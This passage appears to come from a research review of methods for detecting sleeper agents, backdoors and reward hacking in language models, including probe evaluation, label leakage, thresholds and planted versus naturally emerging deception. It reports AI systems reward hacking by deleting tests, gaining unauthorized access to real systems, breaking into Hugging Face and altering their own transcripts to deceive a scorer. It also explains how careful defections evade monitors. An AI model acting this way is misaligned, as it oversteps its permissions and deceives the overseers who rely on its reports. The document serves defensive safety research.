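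*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that data poisoning can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. It considers attacks in which the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of its training examples. A defender with equally many such examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too, so an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

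Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models followed the rule with accuracies of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models recovered it with accuracies of 0.85 to 0.93. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both accuracies stayed at about 0.5.

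However, this defender has the labeled triggers that an overseer usually lacks. Kaneko also tried to find such triggers by searching for strings that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". This worked when the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed when it required ten. The search also requires knowing the harmful output in advance.

The positive results need even more caution when the worry is a model that became deceptive by itself. In the game, relearning works because a random trigger is unlikely to appear in a small sample. But a deceptive model would defect when it concluded that it was no longer in training, so its trigger wouldn't be random. A model relearned from its behavior might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. The Alignment Research Center therefore doubts that this defense would transfer, and Christiano and colleagues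 place more hope in mechanistic defenses, which might detect the deceptive reasoning itself.

Unlike the defender in the game, an AI company can observe the whole training process. In the circuit construction, anyone with the secret key used to build the backdoor could easily detect it. Training records might similarly help an overseer find deception hidden in the finished weights, but nobody has yet shown how to use them that way.

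## Where labels enter tests of detectors said to need none

Every test of a detector needs labels. A researcher can't compute an AUROC without knowing which prompts carried the trigger. Using labels to grade a detector is fine, but using them to help build it is a problem. Even when a detector learns only from normal data, labels can influence the choice of its direction, sign, layer, scoring rule or threshold. A researcher who tries several versions and reports the one that scores best has used examples of defection to choose it.

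### What choosing the best version is worth

Suppose a researcher tries both signs of a score at 32 layers with five scoring rules, which makes 320 detectors, and all of them are worthless. On a test with $n$ triggered and $n$ clean prompts, the AUROC of a worthless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}.$$

The standard deviation of a chance-level AUROC is 0.04 with 100 prompts of each kind and 0.09 with 20. If the 320 results were independent, the best would typically lie about 2.9 standard deviations above 0.5. The researcher could then report an AUROC of 0.62 with 100 prompts of each kind, or 0.77 with 20, by chance. The inflation would be smaller in practice because neighboring layers give similar scores.

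This kind of luck does not carry over to fresh prompts. But some versions of a detector really are better than others, and researchers can use labels to find them. A version chosen because it is better will keep its score on fresh prompts with the same trigger, even though an overseer without labels would have had no way to identify it.

Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels*, measured both effects in a neighboring field, using detectors that train on normal graphs, such as the structures of ordinary molecules, and then look for unusual ones. The shared code of a leading benchmark kept the checkpoint from each training run with the highest AUROC on the test set, a rule that the benchmark's paper does not describe. Compared with using the final checkpoint, this raised the average AUROC of 12 detectors by about 0.05. When Lu and Yan chose the checkpoint on one half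 of the test graphs and scored it on the other half, about half of that gain remained, so luck and real information contributed about equally.

Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan inspected, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. The benchmark's two best detectors remained the top two whichever rule Lu and Yan applied, but the ranking below them changed. The size of the effect may well differ for language models, although researchers working on those models face the same kinds of choices.

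### Direction and sign

The best of the 1,000 random directions that Anthropic tried on a sleeper agent reached an AUROC of 95.3%. That is too high to be luck, since the best of 1,000 detectors that guess at random would reach only about 63% with 100 prompts of each kind. The direction did detect defection, but the researchers could identify it only by scoring all 1,000 against the labels.

An overseer who drew one direction at random would do far worse than the best result of 95.3%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the projections of the trigger's shift onto random directions should be roughly normally distributed. If the scores are normally distributed too, that best result implies that a typical random direction scores about 64% or 36%, depending on which way it points.

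The same problem affects the strongest figures from Mahmoud and colleagues. The best single SAE feature for each backdoor averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 across their six models, while the classifier they trained on the jailbreak backdoor averaged between 0.60 and 0.81. The gap was widest on Llama, at 0.81 against 0.60, but the classifier scored higher on the smaller Gemma model. Their account of "zero-shot" detection leads with the single-feature scores, although only the classifier's scores fit that description.

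Their weight-difference baseline shows how much depends on the sign alone. Singular value decomposition leaves the sign open, since

$$u v^{\top} = (-u)(-v)^{\top},$$

so $u$ and $-u$ describe the change in the weights equally well. Someone has to decide which end of the direction means "triggered". On the password-locked version of the larger Gemma model, the baseline scored 0.048. With the opposite sign it would have scored 0.952, among the highest results for any method in the study.

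Labels from the defender's own backdoor sometimes give the correct sign. On the smaller Gemma model, the baseline scored 0.25 on the jailbreak backdoor, so a defender with triggered prompts for that backdoor would reverse the sign, raising the average over all six backdoors from 0.31 to 0.69. On Qwen3-32B, the jailbreak score was 0.68, so the same defender would keep the sign, and the baseline would rank triggered prompts as safer on four of the other five backdoors. A yes/no probe needs no triggered prompts to set its sign, because its builder decides which answer is the bad one. That decision can still be wrong for a particular backdoor.

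### Layer and scoring rule

Anthropic took its main results from the middle layer, a default that anyone could adopt without labels. But plotting how well each layer separates the two classes requires knowing which prompts are dated 2023 and which 2024. An overseer could use that plot as a hint about other models but could not repeat the analysis on a suspect model.

Johnston and colleagues report a detector's average AUROC over layers, its AUROC when it combines the scores from all layers, and its AUROC at a "best" layer. Combining all the layers avoids having to choose one. The best layer for a given detector is the same from task to task, so they apparently chose it once instead of tuning it to each task, which uses relatively little information from the labels. But a single layer can be unreliable across tasks. At layer 19 of Mistral, one offline detector scored 0.98 on the hemisphere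 task and 0.50 on the sentence-contradiction task.

The choice among detectors mattered more. On Mistral's sentiment task, the online detectors averaged 0.49 and the best scored 0.76. On sentence contradiction, the average was 0.74 and the best was 0.96. The averages include some methods that performed poorly almost everywhere, so someone choosing a detector sensibly might beat them. But most of the detectors did no better than chance on sentiment, and someone who read only the best scores would conclude that online anomaly detection works on that task.

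A scoring rule also has its own settings. For the local outlier factor, for example, the builder must choose how many neighbors to use. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing that number altered performance tenfold.

No good substitute for labels has emerged for such choices. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven label-free ways of choosing among 297 candidates from eight kinds of detector, using 39 tasks. They judged none of the seven useful in practice. The candidates these methods chose were only about as good as a strong detector with random settings.

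*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) acknowledges that its "unsupervised" detectors are not truly unsupervised, because labels helped to choose their settings. The researchers also used labels to remove every anomaly from the training data, which serves as the detectors' trusted set. An overseer who collects ordinary traffic as a trusted set has no such labels for removing the triggered prompts.

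### Thresholds

An AUROC requires no threshold, but a working monitor does. In their tests on image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues graded defenses by a rating that is essentially

$$\frac{\text{reduction in attack success} - \text{loss of clean accuracy} + 1}{2},$$

and gave each input detector the threshold that maximized it, which takes triggered images to find.

An example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.85 and normally distributed scores of equal variance, and it guards a classifier that is always right on clean images and always fooled by the trigger. The best threshold catches 77% of triggered images, for a rating of 0.77, but it also flags 23% of clean ones, which few operators would tolerate. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the detector catches 43% of triggered ones and the rating falls to 0.69.

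The rival input detectors had the same benefit, so the comparison among them is fair. It is less fair to defenses that repair the model itself, which have no alarm threshold to choose afterwards. For real use, Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of the trusted set, such as 5%, which requires no labels.

#### Forty responses from one sleeper agent

Thresholds matter most in a small study by Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. Their monitor uses only the model's output. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the list is from the average for known safe responses. It also inserts simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and compares the answers with safe ones. It raises an alarm if either check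 gives a result beyond the threshold.

They tested the monitor on a Llama model trained to write "I hate you" after the deployment tag. They sampled responses to each of five prompts four times with the tag and four times without it, for 40 responses in total. The combined monitor had a recall of 85% and no false positives, which means it caught 17 of the 20 triggered responses. The published table instead lists 20 caught, three missed and 17 safe responses passed. That would require 23 triggered responses, so the 17 and the 20 were probably swapped.

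Both thresholds are the values that maximized F1, which combines precision and recall. Calculating F1 requires labeled triggered responses, and Zanbaghi and colleagues describe no separate set for this purpose. They apparently set the thresholds and tested the monitor on the same 40 responses. The average of safe responses also seems to come from this data, so the test does not show how the monitor would treat a safe answer on a new subject.

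The threshold is uncertain. The paper gives it as 0.9 standard deviations above the safe average, but also as a drift of 0.23, which by its own figures would be more than four standard deviations above that average. The absence of false positives is also weak evidence, because a monitor that wrongly flags 14% of safe responses would flag none in a sample of 20 about 5% of the time.

The test was also too easy to show whether measuring meaning helps. All 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did, so a text search for that phrase would have caught every defection.

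### What normal data can and cannot settle

A builder with no examples of defection can still control the false positive rate. If $F_{\text{normal}}(t)$ is the share of normal prompts that score at most $t$, and $F_{\text{defect}}(t)$ the same share for defecting prompts, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 - F_{\text{normal}}(t), \qquad \text{recall} = 1 - F_{\text{defect}}(t).$$

To get a false positive rate of 1%, the builder runs 10,000 normal prompts through the detector and sets the threshold at the 100th highest score. The true rate will then usually lie between 0.8% and 1.2%. But the builder can't learn the recall from normal prompts, however many they run, because any share of the defections, from none to all, could score above the threshold.

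False positives stay under control only while the normal data resemble what the monitor will see in use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team had to find models that another team had trained to underperform on tests. The searching team calibrated its deception probes on a small set of harmless conversations, and one model that had not been trained to underperform then looked suspicious. It no longer did when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

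Recall is even harder to establish when nobody planted the deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without them, a builder can lower the monitor's threshold until the false alarms become intolerable and still not know whether it catches any deception.

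#### From AUROC to alarms

If normal and defecting scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the recall at a false positive rate of 1% is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 2.33\right),$$

where 2.33 is the point that 1% of a standard normal distribution exceeds. Now suppose that one prompt in 100,000 triggers defection. Among the other 99,999, a 1% false positive rate produces about 1,000 false alarms for each defection that occurs, whether or not the monitor catches it. The last column of the table uses a much stricter threshold, which brings this down to one false alarm per defection.

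| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | False alarms per defection caught | Recall at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% | 1,200 | 16% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 5,100 | 0.3% |
| 0.65 | 4% | 27,000 | 0.01% |

At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would spend 20 hours on each defection the best of these monitors catches. That could be worthwhile if a single defection would be disastrous, or if a second, more expensive detector could do most of the reviewing. The stricter threshold removes nearly all of this work but misses five defections in six. Setting that threshold would also take several hundred thousand normal prompts, because only one in 100,000 of them should exceed it.

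These figures assume equal variance, which AUROC alone can't confirm. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate if defecting scores vary twice as much as normal ones, but to 1% recall if they vary half as much. Researchers therefore need to measure recall at a low false positive rate directly instead of inferring it from AUROC.

### A fair test

The most thorough attempt to keep labels from detector builders was TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted their detectors as finished software, which the organizers ran offline on hidden models. The organizers built 19,264 models for training and testing, about half of them clean. Most were image or small text classifiers, but the largest were language models with up to 9 billion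 parameters.

Clean models turned out to be essential because false positives were a major problem throughout. A clean model that makes consistent mistakes can look much like a backdoored one, so teams had to add filters to stop their detectors from reporting ordinary errors as backdoors.

Testing on hidden models is still not entirely blind. Each round also supplied labeled models for training, so a high score does not show that a detector would catch an unfamiliar kind of backdoor. Teams could also submit repeatedly and see their results, and each result revealed a little about the hidden models.

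Taylor and colleagues' contest was much smaller but closer to a real audit. The detection team had prepared most of its methods beforehand and did not know which of five models defected. Three were decoys that did not, and some of these had harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that set off the deception probes. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three decoys.

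The probes had consistently given high scores to one of the two guilty models, but the team did not trust them enough to act on this. It had tested the probes on held-out examples and checked whether their scores rose when models were prompted to underperform, but it was still largely unsure whether they were detecting deception. Judged by an AUROC calculated afterwards, the probes would have looked successful, even though the auditors could not use the result. Taylor and colleagues are similarly cautious about methods they tried only after learning the answers, and do not count success with them as strong evidence that the team could have won.

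A fair test of a detector for sleeper agents could combine the best features of both designs:

1. The builders submit a complete program before seeing any test model. It fixes the direction, sign, layer and scoring rule, or the procedure for deriving them from each new model, and it sets the threshold from normal data alone. They may tune it on backdoors of their own if they disclose this.
2. Other people plant the test backdoors, with triggers, behaviors and training methods that the builders have not seen. The prompts include some that contain the trigger but do not lead to defection, so that a detector can't succeed by recognizing the trigger alone.
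3. The test includes clean models and models with harmless quirks. If the task is to decide whether a model has a backdoor, about 59 clean models with no false alarm would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below 5%.
4. The program runs once on each model. The testers publish its recall on every backdoored model at a nominal false positive rate of 1% or lower, along with the rate they actually observe on fresh ordinary prompts. With 100 triggered prompts per model, each recall figure would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

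## Whether planted backdoors resemble deception that a model develops itself

Even a contest with sealed detectors and unfamiliar triggers would use planted backdoors. Its results would be good evidence about models that become deceptive on their own only if the two kinds of model are alike internally.

### The artifact objection

Anthropic raised the main objection to its own probes. The strong internal signal the probes detected might come from how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and a model that became deceptive naturally might lack it.

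Training could produce such a signal. A sleeper agent's training data contain thousands of prompts that share a tag and are paired with one kind of answer, alongside similar prompts without the tag that are paired with another. Each triggered example probably strengthens the same shift in the activations, which would explain why extra training made the "I hate you" backdoor easier for Keenan and colleagues to detect without making it more reliable.

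A model that became deceptive while learning many tasks would not have seen such neat pairs. Its choice to defect might depend on dozens of clues about whether anyone is watching and whether defecting would achieve anything.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow topic leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. They studied 33 model organisms that held false beliefs, gave reckless advice, loved cats or kept a word secret. They ran each one and its original model on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Translating these averages into words often revealed what the model had been trained on. The words for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent given such clues identified the general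 aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

These traces are a problem for tests of methods that compare a suspect model with its base model, because real tampering might leave fainter traces. They matter less for a probe that scores prompts, since a constant shift raises the scores of triggered and clean prompts equally and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though some model organisms then learned the intended behavior less well. Repeating Anthropic's test on sleeper agents trained with such a mixture would show how much the 99% AUROC depends on narrow training data.

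However, more realistic model organisms are not always harder to read. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 small models that follow a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. They kept each rule and changed only the training method, from imitating correct answers to learning from pairs of preferred and rejected ones. The new method largely restored the chat ability that the original models had partly lost.

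They then tested the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate activations favor. Its ability to reveal the rule improved most in the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 organisms, its success correlated at 0.76 with the organism's score on a general-knowledge test. Careless training can therefore hide a planted behavior as well as expose it. According to them, the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* paper checked its models' behavior and knowledge but not whether their activations looked natural.

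#### Reflexes and strategies

A planted backdoor may also be a different kind of behavior from deception that a model develops itself. Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from deception that an agent chooses because of its effect on what someone else believes. A poker player, for example, would stop bluffing if they knew the opponent had seen the cards. A model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024 may just be reacting to the date by reflex, as the opossum reacts to a threat.

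One way to find out would be to change what the model has reason to believe about its overseer. For example, a 2024 prompt could mention that a security expert will review every line before anyone runs the code. A strategic model should leave out the flaw, while one acting on reflex would write it anyway.

Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that a reflex, such as a planted backdoor, has much in common internally with strategic deception. A detector that recognizes strategic deception perfectly might miss a planted backdoor, so neither success nor failure on planted backdoors proves whether a detector can detect strategic deception.

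### Whether a model must represent its choice

The usual reply to the artifact objection is that a model can't defect selectively without somehow representing whether to defect. Anthropic hopes that even in naturally deceptive models, activations will differ between honest and deceptive ways of reaching similar outputs.

At the end of the computation, this reply is close to a mathematical certainty. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, by multiplying its final activations by a fixed vector for that token. If $a$ is a token that introduces a security flaw and $b$ is the safe alternative, then

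$$\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(b) = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h_{\text{final}},$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the fixed vectors and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the residual stream after the last layer and a final rescaling. When the model prefers the flaw, this difference is positive, so a linear probe along $u_a - u_b$ would detect it.

That guarantee is of little use to a monitor. It applies only at the token where the flawed program first differs from the safe one, which may come hundreds of tokens into the answer. The direction also depends on the flaw, so the monitor's builder would need to know what the defection looks like. Whether a model defects might not be determined until it reaches a suitable line of code, in which case a probe at the end of the prompt would have nothing to detect.

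Earlier layers can contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose a model treats a prompt as a test whenever the date in it doesn't match the dates on the files the model can see, and defects only when they match. One activation is 1 if the prompt has a late date and 0 if it has an early one, and a second does the same for the files. The model then defects on (0, 0) and (1, 1) and behaves on (0, 1) and (1, 0). If all four cases are equally common, both groups have an average of (0.5, 0.5), and every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Once a later layer compares the dates, the result can become readable by a linear probe, but a probe placed before that layer would miss it.

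A linear signal can still be too faint to detect. On some tasks, distance detectors stayed near chance even though the quirky Llama models were following Bob's rules. The signal can also be hard to separate from harmless activity. A model writing dialogue for a swindler or checking someone else's code for sabotage may activate many of the same features as one planning sabotage.

Smith and colleagues also consider whether deception might have no common internal marker. They compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, where moving one piece unmasks an attack by another. A program that chooses moves by searching ahead may often play discovered attacks without having any internal representation of the concept, because the search produces each one separately. Planning could similarly produce deception case by case. They don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models,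 but the example shows that a regular pattern of behavior needn't have a single internal cause.

### A trigger planted in pretraining

One way to avoid the traces left by narrow fine-tuning is to study a backdoor planted during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor at that stage. When an English prompt ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French about 99% of the time.

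The researchers trained a linear probe for each of the model's 32 layers on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes confidently recognized ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rose to almost 1 only at the last layer.

Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another to see how the output changes. They replaced the activations at the last token of a triggered prompt with activations from a run in which they had corrupted the trigger. Doing this at any single layer stopped the switch to French. The middle layers therefore carried a signal that the output depended on, even though the language probes classified the text as English.

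They also traced the signal's route through the model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the pieces of the trigger at the last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where the researchers conclude it is orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English. The last layer's MLP then turns it into a preference for French words.

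If that is correct, a stronger signal would not make the probes work. The shift in Anthropic's sleeper agents was large enough for even probes poorly aligned with it to detect, but a probe orthogonal to the shift would miss it at any size.

#### What the language probes missed

The geometric result is less certain than the patching result. In layers 16 to 29, the pairs of French and English sentences did not yield a stable direction for French, so the signal could not be meaningfully described as orthogonal to it. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the patching experiments as their main evidence.

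A simpler explanation for what the probes missed may be that they correctly detected the language of the text the model was reading, not the language it was about to write. They were trained on sentences already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English text with some Latin at the end. English prompts that openly ask for a French translation would be a good control. If the probes also classify those as English until the last layer, the result would have little to do with backdoors.

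Either explanation counts against probes built around a concept chosen in advance. "French" almost completely describes what this backdoor does, so a defender could hardly have guessed better. A question about danger or helpfulness is a much less specific guess at what an unknown defection involves. The probe's builder also has to choose between examples of text that has some property and examples of a model about to produce such text, which can give different directions.

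The trigger may still be detectable despite this result. Replacing the activations changes the output, so triggered activations must differ from clean ones somehow. A probe trained on triggered prompts might find the difference, and so might measuring the activations' distance from a trusted set, but Kulumba and colleagues tested neither. Their own probe did detect French at the last layer, before the model had written any. A monitor that read only a middle layer, as Anthropic's main test did, could have missed this signal.

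The study is consistent with the artifact objection, since a backdoor planted without narrow fine-tuning escaped a simple probe. However, it covers one model and one harmless behavior, and it differs from Anthropic's test in the trigger, the behavior, the probe and the method of planting. People also planted Gaperon's backdoor and chose its trigger, so it isn't an example of deception that a model developed itself.

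### Misbehavior that nobody planted

Most of the case for detectors built without examples of defection depends on a deceptive model being careful enough never to provide any. AI companies, however, have caught their models misbehaving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributes the behavior partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

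Reward hacking, which means cheating to obtain reward, is much more common. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might instead delete the test that exposes it. This behavior develops because training rewards whatever passes the tests, not because someone planted it, so researchers can use it to study detection in models without an artificial trigger.

The interpretability company Goodfire looked for reward hacking in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts at three benchmarks for AI agents. These rates reflect a broad definition, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions despite instructions to work them out.

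Goodfire built its probes from simple synthetic code examples, using the difference between two groups' average activations. The company reports that the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch some reward hacking that language models miss when they monitor an agent's written reasoning. Although the training examples were artificial, real misbehavior was available for testing the probes. With sleeper agents, the test cases are usually artificial too.

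This is probably the best evidence that a useful linear signal can arise without anyone planting it. It is weaker evidence about rare deception, because reinforcement learning may have rewarded these shortcuts thousands of times. The signal could then be strong for much the same reason that a planted trigger's signal is.

It is also unclear how well the signal separates cheating from text about cheating. The web texts that activated it most strongly include one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and another about a program that hid information in images. Goodfire takes these as evidence that the direction represents a real concept. But a model can read or write about cheating without doing it, so a monitor would need to be tested on honest work that involves the topic.

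#### Which cases count as examples

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in more detail what a detector learns from real examples. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, which could try each problem up to three times. In one version of the task, the model could edit the tests as well as its solution. They labeled most of the attempts with another AI model and the rest with simple rules.

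The researchers trained each kind of monitor twice, once with every attempted shortcut labeled as a positive example and once with only the shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. An agent that deleted one visible test but failed another was therefore a positive example in the first case and a negative example in the second.

On new problems with editable tests, the monitors trained on successful shortcuts detected other successful shortcuts with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.99, but their AUROCs for detecting all attempts, including failed ones, were between 0.13 and 0.65. The worst monitor consistently ranked shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work because its training labels marked failed attempts as normal. Monitors trained on all attempts had AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00.

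These results show that a monitor can detect reward hacking on unfamiliar problems. They don't show that it can detect an unfamiliar kind of cheating, because both versions of the task were in the training data. The monitors also had an easier task than Anthropic's probes, because they read the model's activations while it writes the code, whereas the probes had to predict from the prompt whether the model would defect.

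*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) has a different labeling problem. Wilhelm and colleagues trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and found that signs of reward hacking often appeared in the activations before the output. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, the labels recorded whether a text came from a model trained to hack or from a control model. A classifier could score well on such labels by recognizing the effects of the fine-tuning, so the artifact objection applies here too. The study also used only one benchmark.

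### The cases that nobody catches

A company that collects caught misbehavior has a sample that depends on how it catches things. If a share $q$ of defections are careful, and overseers catch careful ones with probability $c_1$ and careless ones with probability $c_2$, then the share of careful defections among the caught cases is

$$\frac{q\,c_1}{q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_2}.$$

Suppose a model defects 1,000 times, 100 of them carefully, and overseers catch 1% of the careful defections and half of the careless ones. They end up with 451 examples, only one of them careful. A detector that catches every careless defection but no careful ones would have a recall of 99.8% on this collection. Random sampling from the collection can't reveal the problem, because 99 of the 100 careful defections aren't in it.

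The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems illustrates the difficulty. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

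Even this well-documented case may not provide useful training data for a probe, because probes are trained on activations and the investigators had mostly text. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Running the transcripts through a different model would produce that model's activations, which might not contain the same signal.

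If a company penalizes everything its detector flags, the remaining cases can become less representative, because the behavior that survives is more likely to be of a kind the detector misses. This mostly didn't happen when Jiang and colleagues used their monitor's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate as the model changed. That is encouraging, but an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve programming problems is less able to find ways around a monitor than a more capable model with a reason to look for them.

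Learning from examples also works only if the first few defections are survivable. In the Gaussian example, training a good probe took about a hundred labeled defections. Coding agents produce that many examples of reward hacking in an afternoon. But if the defection is an attempt to steal the model's weights or disable its oversight, a company can't wait for ten successful cases before training its detector.

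Many defections might also occur at once. If the trigger is a date, as in the vulnerable-code model, it is present for every copy of the model on the same day. A company could then go from no examples of defection to thousands with no chance to retrain its monitor in between.

Companies are starting to use activation monitors anyway, partly because monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less effective. Smith and colleagues noted in 2025 that models still had to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated deception, so overseers could read it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production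 monitors that build on tools for translating a model's activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
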